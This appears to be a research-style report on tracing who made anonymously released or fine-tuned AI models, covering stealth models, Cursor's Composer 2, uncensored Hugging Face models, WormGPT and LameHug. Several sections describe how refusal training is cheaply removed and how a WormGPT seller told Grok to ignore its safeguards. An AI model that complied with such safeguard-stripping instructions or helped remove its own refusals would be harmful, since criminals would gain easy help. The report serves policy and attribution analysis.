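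Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was its own model, after a week in which the most popular public theory about the model's origin was wrong. None of the reasons that developers gave Reuters for their views concerned chips, buildings or electricity, and Xiaomi's announcement does not describe the hardware or its location.

The footprint may not have been very large in any case. MiMo-V2-Pro uses 42 billion of its weights for each token. If Xiaomi trained it on 30 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for V4, the usual formula gives:

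6 × (42 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

About 2,500 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do this in three months while drawing roughly 3 MW. A satellite analyst could easily have missed a site that small.

OpenRouter presumably knew who supplied Hunter Alpha, since it had to send users' requests to someone's servers, but it did not answer Reuters' questions about the model. When another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, appeared in August, OpenRouter said that the provider had "chosen to remain anonymous" and that the platform only routed requests to it, tbreak reports. A government with legal authority over OpenRouter could probably have obtained a company name within days, although the name might have been an intermediary's.

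Xiaomi could learn about the model's users, who had not been told who made it. They sent and received more than a trillion tokens during the test, and the listing included a warning that the provider was logging every prompt and answer. Some of this traffic came from programming tools and may have included companies' private code.

### Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha

Outsiders do sometimes guess correctly. OpenRouter's page lists 13 other models with similar code names. Notes on five of them identify the finished products, which include OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Mistral Large 3 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The other eight have no such note, but the maker of at least one, Pony Alpha, is known. It appeared in February 2026, and Z.ai, also called Zhipu, confirmed five days later that the model was its own.

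At first, people also suggested that Pony Alpha was a DeepSeek, Grok or Claude model. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, the evidence soon pointed to Z.ai because the model sometimes called itself GLM, the name of Z.ai's series, and its style and release date fitted. That account was written after the confirmation, so it may make the evidence look clearer than it was at the time.

Ox Alpha is a better test, because the research firm CTGT published its analysis two days before Z.ai confirmed that the model was a new GLM. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* describes the method. Every language model has a tokenizer, a fixed scheme for splitting text into pieces, and different developers' tokenizers produce different numbers of pieces from the same text. CTGT counted the pieces for 11 samples, including Thai, Arabic, Korean and emoji, and all 11 counts matched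 the GLM-5 family. Ox Alpha also returned an unusual error message that GLM models return when Z.ai hosts them.

The tokenizer mainly identifies the model's ancestor. Z.ai had already published the weights of an earlier GLM-5 model, so another company could have trained that model further, kept its tokenizer and matched all 11 counts. The error message is better evidence about who was running the servers. Z.ai was the simplest explanation for both. But before the confirmation, the technology site Wccftech first leaned towards Z.ai and then suggested Microsoft, according to tbreak.

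### The label in Cursor's traffic

Cursor released Composer 2 under its own name. Its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), attributes the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". "Continued" implies that Cursor started from an existing model, but the post does not name one.

A user called Fynn found the name on the day of the launch. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a local program that displays each request before forwarding it. One request contained the model's internal identifier, which included the account name "anysphere" (Cursor's parent company) and the string "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". In that string, "kimi-k2p5" refers to Kimi K2.5 and "rl" to reinforcement learning, while "0317" is probably a date and "s515" a training step.

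The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model themselves. Both accounts could be true, since several people may have started examining it once the rumour spread.

An identifier is weak evidence by itself, because engineers can call a model whatever they like. Both companies settled the question by confirming the model's origin. Cursor's Lee Robinson acknowledged the open-source base within hours. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks must therefore have known both the customer and the base model before the public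 did.

Composer 2's origin might have taken longer to identify without the careless label. Fynn noted that Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for the previous version, Composer 1.5, and the company soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Cursor had also avoided the question before. When it released the first Composer in October 2025, Willison noticed that the company did not say whether it had trained the model from scratch. When asked directly whether the model was a fine-tune of an open one, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied that the company's main focus was on reinforcement learning.

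Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). VentureBeat suggests that Cursor had motives for hiding the model's origin, since investors valued it at $29.3 billion partly as a research company and some American customers would be uneasy about a Chinese base model. Within days Cursor published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 and says Cursor chose it after testing several qualities, including its knowledge of programming.

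Composer 2's origin also mattered legally, because Kimi K2.5's licence has a clause that covers derivatives. A user quoted it in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have complied at first. Moonshot evidently had no complaint, but it could hardly enforce such a clause against a company it did not know was using its model.

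### A derivative larger than its ancestor

Dataconomy quotes Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute to modify Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot used to make it.

The proportion is hard to check. Cursor had just faced criticism for relying on someone else's work, so it had a reason to emphasise its own contribution. Robinson's figure also depends on what Cursor counted. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts at a task, and counting that work would raise Cursor's share. The Decoder reports the quarter as a share of pretraining, which would be a different claim.

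Even so, the figure gives a rough idea of the project's size. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, training the base model took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor's part took about 1.7 × 10^25. At 40% of peak speed, Cursor's part would occupy 5,600 H100s for three months and draw about 7 MW. Reinforcement learning usually runs less efficiently, and at 10% of peak speed the same work would need 22,500 H100s and 29 MW. Cursor used Nvidia's newer B300s, so it would have needed fewer chips.

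A derivative model can therefore have as large a physical footprint as a model trained from scratch. People who call derivatives cheap and deniable usually mean small fine-tunes, and Composer 2 was evidently not a small fine-tune.

The technical report also describes a production training job spread across GPUs in three regions, with clusters in the United States and Europe generating the model's attempts at programming tasks. After each training step, these clusters downloaded the latest changes to the weights from shared cloud storage, so they needed no direct connection to the training cluster. The compressed changes took up only a few gigabytes, while a full copy of the model would take up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. This is stronger evidence than the small experiments with DiLoCo that developers can divide reinforcement learning among distant sites, though a central cluster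 still produced the updates to the weights.

Cursor's name was on Composer 2, so nobody needed to find any of those sites to identify its maker. Finding them also wouldn't have revealed the model it was built from.

### Who holds the evidence

| Model | Ancestor | Maker | Distributor | Missing at release | Time until the maker confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | None named | Z.ai | OpenRouter | Maker | 5 days |
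| Hunter Alpha | None named | Xiaomi | OpenRouter | Maker | 7 days |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor | Cursor | Ancestor | About a day |
| Ox Alpha | None named | Z.ai | OpenRouter | Maker | About 6 days |

A model tends to retain evidence of the older model it was built from. If the weights are public, researchers can compare them with those of older models, and otherwise they can compare tokenizers and answers. Test scores are less reliable evidence. In Cursor's own tests, further training raised the score on the company's programming benchmark from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2, so a user who saw only those scores would have had little reason to suspect that one was built from the other.

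The maker's identity is more likely to appear in contracts, staff accounts and records of rented chips. The distributor has its supplier's address and perhaps its payment details. Investigators may need to identify the base model's developer, the finished model's maker and the distributor, because each controls something different. Moonshot could say what it had put into Kimi K2.5, but only Cursor could say what its own training had changed, and only the distributor could cut off access immediately. An investigator who traced a harmful answer from Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 and stopped there could blame a company that had never seen the finished model.

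Hunter Alpha and Composer 2 provide little evidence about makers who are determined to hide. Xiaomi wanted feedback and a week of free publicity, and it later published the weights of a successor, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, under its own name. Cursor was selling a product to customers who knew whom they were paying. Both companies had offices, employees and reputations, and neither had much to gain by lying when asked about its model's origin.

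A maker who wanted to stay hidden would probably not run a paid service or send requests through OpenRouter, and could instead publish the weights anonymously for other people to run. Researchers might still recognise the base model, but its developer would usually have no contract with the uploader and no record of what the uploader did with the download.

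## Cheap fine-tunes of open-weight models by unnamed people

Composer 2 probably took thousands of chips to train and came from a well-known company, but most derivatives of open-weight models are far smaller. Small fine-tunes by unnamed people are the best evidence for the claim that some AI training is as deniable as malware.

### Why a fine-tune needs so little

Most of the cost of training a model comes from teaching it general knowledge and skills. DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens, from which the model learned grammar, facts and programming. Anyone who downloads the weights gets these for free. A fine-tuner usually wants to change only the model's behavior, such as its style or how readily it refuses requests. A few thousand examples can be enough for that, which amounts to millions of tokens rather than trillions.

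Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method, reduces the work further. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. In ordinary training, the developer may change every number in a matrix W. With LoRA, the developer leaves W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. The computer multiplies these together and adds the result to W:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At a "rank" of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The method works when the desired change is simple enough to represent with such thin matrices.

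Training with LoRA still requires running the whole model to find its errors. But training also requires extra working data for every number that may change, and LoRA changes far fewer numbers, so it needs much less hardware. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey, notes that the finished add-on usually takes up only a few megabytes.

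### Twenty minutes on one chip

Suppose somebody fine-tunes Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights, on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. The usual formula, which slightly overstates the work for LoRA, gives:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish the job in about 20 minutes, which costs 67 cents at a rental price of $2 an hour. Small jobs often use chips less efficiently, but even at 10% of peak speed this one would take 81 minutes and cost under $3.

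Researchers who publish their computing costs report similar amounts. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) reports more than 40,000 small modifications to existing models. In one experiment, each modification of Qwen3-8B used 270 questions and answers, took 42 seconds on an H100 and cost about 2 cents. Writing the training text can cost more than the computing. In another experiment, the researchers paid about $120 for a commercial model to generate the text.

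Larger projects are cheap too. The experiments for *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), including pilots and follow-ups, cost $88.60 for 109 hours on rented gaming cards. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports 108 fine-tunes of models with 3 to 8 billion weights for about $1,012, or roughly $9 each.

A very large model needs more hardware, mainly to hold it in memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could barely hold the model. Renting 32 for a day, to leave room for working data, would cost about $1,500. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, acknowledges in CTC Sentinel (2026) that K3 is too big for anyone's home computer, but calls this a logistical barrier that falls as soon as somebody with enough hardware decides to run it.

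The table compares these jobs with the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run, at $2 per chip-hour and 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

| Job | H100s | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 270 questions and answers | 1 | 0.01 | $0.02 | 1.3 kW |
| Qwen3-8B, 10,000 examples | 1 | 0.3 | $0.67 | 1.3 kW |
| Kimi K3, one full day | 32 | 768 | $1,536 | 42 kW |
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 70 million | $140 million | 13 MW |

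No method of finding data centers could detect the 10,000-example job, which draws 1.3 kilowatts for 20 minutes. Under the scheme that Seferis and Fist proposed, cloud companies would not notice it either, because they would examine only customers' jobs of at least 10^24 FLOP. That is about two million times the compute this job uses.

### Removing the safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests late in development, and a fine-tuner can undo this cheaply. In 2023, researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight model to about 1% on a single graphics card, for less than $200. More recent figures for smaller models are much lower. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-weight model on 2,500 harmful examples to create the deliberately harmful comparison model its defence required. This took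 62 seconds on four H200s, the H100's successor, which is about four chip-minutes, or well under a dollar. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that as few as 70 training steps undid the safeguards of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b.

Some people skip training and edit the weights directly to suppress the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal. This used to require expertise, but a free program released in late 2025 reduced it to a single command, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

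Hadley writes that modifying the largest models has uncertain results and often damages their performance. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were publicly available modified versions without safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals, so an attacker would sometimes have got help from an unmodified model too.

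### Thousands of models, about a thousand makers

Three recent studies counted modified models on Hugging Face, one of the most popular sites for sharing open-weight models.

10a Labs searched the site for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using keywords in several languages and the pages of known uploaders. The search found 17,727 candidates, which an AI model sorted into categories. The company counted 3,471 original models whose makers had removed safeguards, and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. No human checked a sample of the sorting, so the error rate is unknown.

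*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) maps 17,104 models and the datasets and older models they came from. Starting from 1,218 models already known to be uncensored, a program inferred which of the others were too and found 11,598. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all were uncensored, which suggests an error rate below about 4%.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) counted 8,608 repositories of modified models. More than half used a file format designed for consumer hardware.

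The totals differ mainly because Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards, whereas 10a Labs' count of 3,471 includes only models whose safeguards somebody deliberately removed. Their broader definition also affects the download figures. Lin and colleagues found 25 uncensored models with more than a million downloads each, but the most popular, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral published under its own name. Many of the downloads of these models therefore have nothing to do with anonymous fine-tuners. Sokhansanj also found that the top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads.

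The makers are harder to identify than the models. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers, 61% of whom had published only one modified model. Makers published about 89 new modified models a month before the one-command program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. Over those four and a half months, the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

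Copying is much more centralised, with three accounts producing 52% of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, is run by a self-described team that takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions on its page. Another belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them uncensored. An investigator could probably contact the people behind either account within a day. But only 24% of the makers also redistribute models, so whoever uploaded a copy often had no part in removing the safeguards.

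The second-largest redistributor and its 936 copies had disappeared from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs published its study, but other accounts still offered versions of the same models. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models had spread to at least one of five other hosting sites.

The studies provide less evidence about harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had legitimate uses, and any of the applications may have no users.

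### The models behind WormGPT

WormGPT shows that a model's name may reveal little about its seller. The original appeared on a hacker forum in 2023 as a paid chatbot that would help with crime. Its creator, who called himself "Last", had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had released two years earlier. In August 2023, about two months after the public launch, the journalist Brian Krebs identified the person behind the alias. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* describes him as a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. The service closed the day Krebs published his article.

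Other sellers then adopted the WormGPT name. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks, examines two versions advertised on another forum in October 2024 and February 2025. Customers used both through the messaging service Telegram. Simonovich got access to each and used prompts to extract its hidden instructions.

The February 2025 version, sold by "keanu", identified itself as running on xAI's commercial model, Grok. Simonovich concluded that the seller was sending customers' requests to xAI, with instructions telling Grok to ignore its safeguards, rather than offering a new model. If so, xAI should have records of the account and could search its logs for the wording of the instructions, much as Anthropic searched for distillation.

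The other version, sold by "xzin0vich", had instructions not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open-weight model from Mistral. The chatbot also gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design, but it could have been repeating text it had been given, because Mistral publishes those details and a language model normally cannot inspect its own architecture. The leaked instruction is better evidence, since the seller had little reason to mention Mixtral unless the service used it. Simonovich thought the seller had probably also fine-tuned the model on criminal material, but did not prove this.

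The evidence for both base models therefore comes from conversations with the chatbots. CyberScoop and TechRepublic reported the findings on Simonovich's authority, so their articles aren't independent confirmation. The Mixtral and Grok identifications are both plausible, but xAI's logs would be much better evidence for Grok than anything the chatbot said about itself.

Neither identification revealed who the seller was. Simonovich knew "keanu" and "xzin0vich" only by their forum names, and tracing the model to xAI or Mistral would not have changed that. An investigator would have a better chance of finding the sellers through the forum accounts, the payments, or xzin0vich's Telegram channel, which had about 7,500 members. The origin of GPT-J was already public when Krebs named the original author in 2023, and he did so by finding the person behind a forum alias.

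### LameHug and its hosted Qwen model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned that government offices were receiving emails, supposedly from a ministry official, with a malicious attachment. The attachment installed a program that the team named LameHug. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) explains that the program sent written descriptions of tasks to a language model, which turned them into commands to run on the victim's computer. These commands collected information about the machine and copied office documents for the attackers to steal.

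The model was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion weights. The attackers used it through Hugging Face's online service, so they needed no chips of their own. CERT-UA reported no sign that they had modified it.

CERT-UA linked the operation with "moderate" confidence to APT28, the group that Germany later blamed for the intrusion at its air traffic control company. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, repeats this assessment. CERT-UA published its report on 17 July, a week after it first heard of the emails, which was quick even compared with the faster cyber cases.

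Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA did not explain its reasons for the attribution, so it is harder to tell what it rested on. The report mentions several of the usual traces of an intrusion, including a hijacked email account and servers, and targets that would interest Russia. The model cannot have helped much, because anyone can use Qwen, and its origin would have pointed to China. Hugging Face could presumably have looked up the accounts that sent LameHug's requests.

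The attribution has also become firmer as others have repeated it. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used American catalogue of attack methods, records that the program has been attributed to APT28 but omits that CERT-UA had "moderate" confidence. Other analysts may have found more evidence by then, but a reader of the entry could easily overestimate how certain the original investigators were.

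| Tool | Model | How the operator used it | Named actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WormGPT | GPT-J, open-weight | As the basis of a paid service | A programmer in Portugal, after about two months |
| WormGPT from "keanu" | Grok, closed | Through xAI's service | None |
| WormGPT from "xzin0vich" | Mixtral, open-weight | Unknown, possibly fine-tuned | None |
| LameHug | Qwen 2.5-Coder, open-weight | Through Hugging Face's service | APT28, after a week |

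### Open models in the attacks of autumn 2026

These cases are old for AI, and attackers have since come to use open models more often. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a statement about attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to publicly available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to commercial models.

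The software directs a model through the stages of an attack. Security testers built it to find weaknesses in their clients' systems, and attackers have adopted it. According to the NCSC, the weaknesses these attackers exploit are not new, and good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

These attacks are reportedly noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone designs quieter software. A victim may notice an attack at once and recognise that an AI agent is carrying it out, but still not know who started the agent. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these programs, so finding it on a network barely narrows the list of suspects.

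The NCSC also refers to open models in general, not to fine-tunes. Of the cases above, only the original WormGPT and perhaps the Mixtral version involved a modified model. The attackers behind LameHug used a standard one. Attackers may often need only instructions and added software, in which case there may be no fine-tuner to identify, and the unnamed person worth finding is the one using the model.

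### How far the comparison with malware holds

People who fine-tune models are about as hard to find while they work as people who write malware. Both need a computer, some skill and perhaps a rented server, and neither works anywhere that would look unusual from outside. Fine-tuning may take less skill than writing malware, now that a single command can remove a model's safeguards. More than a thousand people have published models with their safeguards removed, and far more could.

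Uploaders may use disposable accounts. A maker who publishes one model and never returns gives investigators little to compare, as did the Shadow Brokers, whose only known theft remains publicly unsolved. Most of the makers that 10a Labs counted published one model and didn't return, though many are presumably hobbyists who lost interest and aren't hiding.

A private fine-tune can be even easier to deny than malware. To do damage, malware usually has to run on the victim's computer, where investigators can collect and study it. A fine-tuned model can write fraudulent emails on its owner's machine, so the victim receives only the emails. There is also no account or provider's log to examine, as Hadley points out. If nobody suspects that a fine-tune exists, nobody will investigate it.

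But a published fine-tune is easy to trace to its base. 10a Labs determined where the base model came from in all but 6.3% of cases, and the exceptions were mostly copies with unusual names and missing descriptions. That success rate overstates investigators' ability to trace models, because it depends largely on what uploaders wrote, and few of them were trying to hide the base.

A determined uploader could delete the description but would find the weights harder to disguise. An investigator can subtract the suspected base model's weights from those of a published LoRA fine-tune. If the guess is right, the result is B × A, a small change with a very simple structure; otherwise, it looks like the difference between two unrelated models. Compression blurs this comparison, and heavier retraining would defeat it in this simple form, but fine-tunes are cheap because they change so little.

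The base model does not identify the fine-tuner, but hosting sites may have records that do. They can log an uploader's email address, IP addresses and activity times, and a court may be able to order them to hand these over. A careful uploader can falsify or conceal most of this. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face intervenes only when users report a model, so the account may be long abandoned by the time anyone asks for the records. The site has less information about people who only download models, since most of its public models can be downloaded without an account.

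No study has tested how many uploaders investigators could identify with full access to these records. 10a Labs deliberately did not try to identify anyone, so its count of 1,055 makers may include people whom investigators could identify.

Using a model for crime leaves further evidence. A fraudster has to receive money, and an intruder has to control servers and remove stolen files. Investigators sometimes reach the attacker's own machines. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that one security company found an attacker's instructions to an AI model on private servers, while another monitored an attacker's infrastructure and reconstructed how AI had helped write the malware. Police who seize a suspect's computer may find the modified model itself. Such evidence usually identifies the person who used the model, who may have downloaded it from a stranger. Finding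 it also requires an investigation, and the same article cites an American estimate that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

The phrase "as deniable as malware" therefore fairly describes making a fine-tune, and understates how deniable it is if the maker keeps the model private. Criminal use is less deniable, because anyone who uses a fine-tuned model in an intrusion or a fraud faces the same investigators as any other criminal, and those investigators have often succeeded in naming people.

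### Holding the base model's publisher responsible

One reply to the worry about anonymous fine-tunes is that a fine-tuner adds very little. Ten million tokens of training can make a model willing to help an attacker, but its skill at writing code or explaining chemistry comes from the company that trained the base model. On this view, the act that matters is the release of the base model, which is easy to attribute because the company puts its name on it.

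The figures on modified models support the reply in part. 10a Labs traced 57% of them to Western base models and 38% to Chinese ones. Models from Meta, Google and Mistral made up 84% of the Western share, and Alibaba's Qwen made up 80% of the Chinese share. Four companies were therefore the source of about 78% of the total (0.57 × 0.84 + 0.38 × 0.80). A government can identify these companies even if it cannot find the thousand or so people who uploaded the modified models.

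It could also ask developers to try to strip their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results, as Hadley proposes. Hadley knows of no major open-weight release that has come with such a test. Hadley also suggests that hosting companies that run stripped models at scale carry out checks. These would help with a model the size of Kimi K3 but not with one that runs on a laptop.

The argument is weakest when the fine-tuner has data that the base model lacks. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular individuals. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many were intended for making sexual images without consent. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The base model could already draw people, but not a private person whose photographs were missing from its training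 data. The fine-tuner supplied the photographs that made the variant harmful, and the base model's publisher could not have tested for that harm in advance. Fine-tuning a text model on stolen company emails to imitate an employee would be a similar case.

Few things are this easy to add to a model. Teaching it a difficult general skill takes much more data and computing, as Cursor's large further training run suggests, and a project of that size loses much of its anonymity. The exception therefore applies more to narrow harms, some of them serious, than to the broad dangerous abilities that most worry governments.

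Open base models are also getting stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. On a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to CTC Sentinel. CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks, so a fine-tuner would have had little to remove.

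The base model may still limit what a fine-tune can do, but that limit becomes less reassuring as base models improve. Someone who spends the same few dollars on fine-tuning each year gets a more capable model each time, because somebody else has paid for the improvement.

Added tools also raise the limit. The hacking software in the NCSC's statement lets a model scan networks, try an attack, and try again when it fails. The software's developers supply those abilities, not the model's publisher. 10a Labs found the same arrangement in 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators on GitHub, which combined ordinary redistributed models with instructions and other programs. A company that tests its model without such tools could underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

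Identifying a model's publisher also doesn't show who committed the offence. Alibaba was publicly known to have made the Qwen model that the LameHug malware used, but it had no evident part in the attack on Ukraine. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face, which could have blocked its requests. If the attackers had run their own copy of the weights, neither company could have stopped them, but CERT-UA would still have had the emails, the hijacked servers and the malware as evidence.
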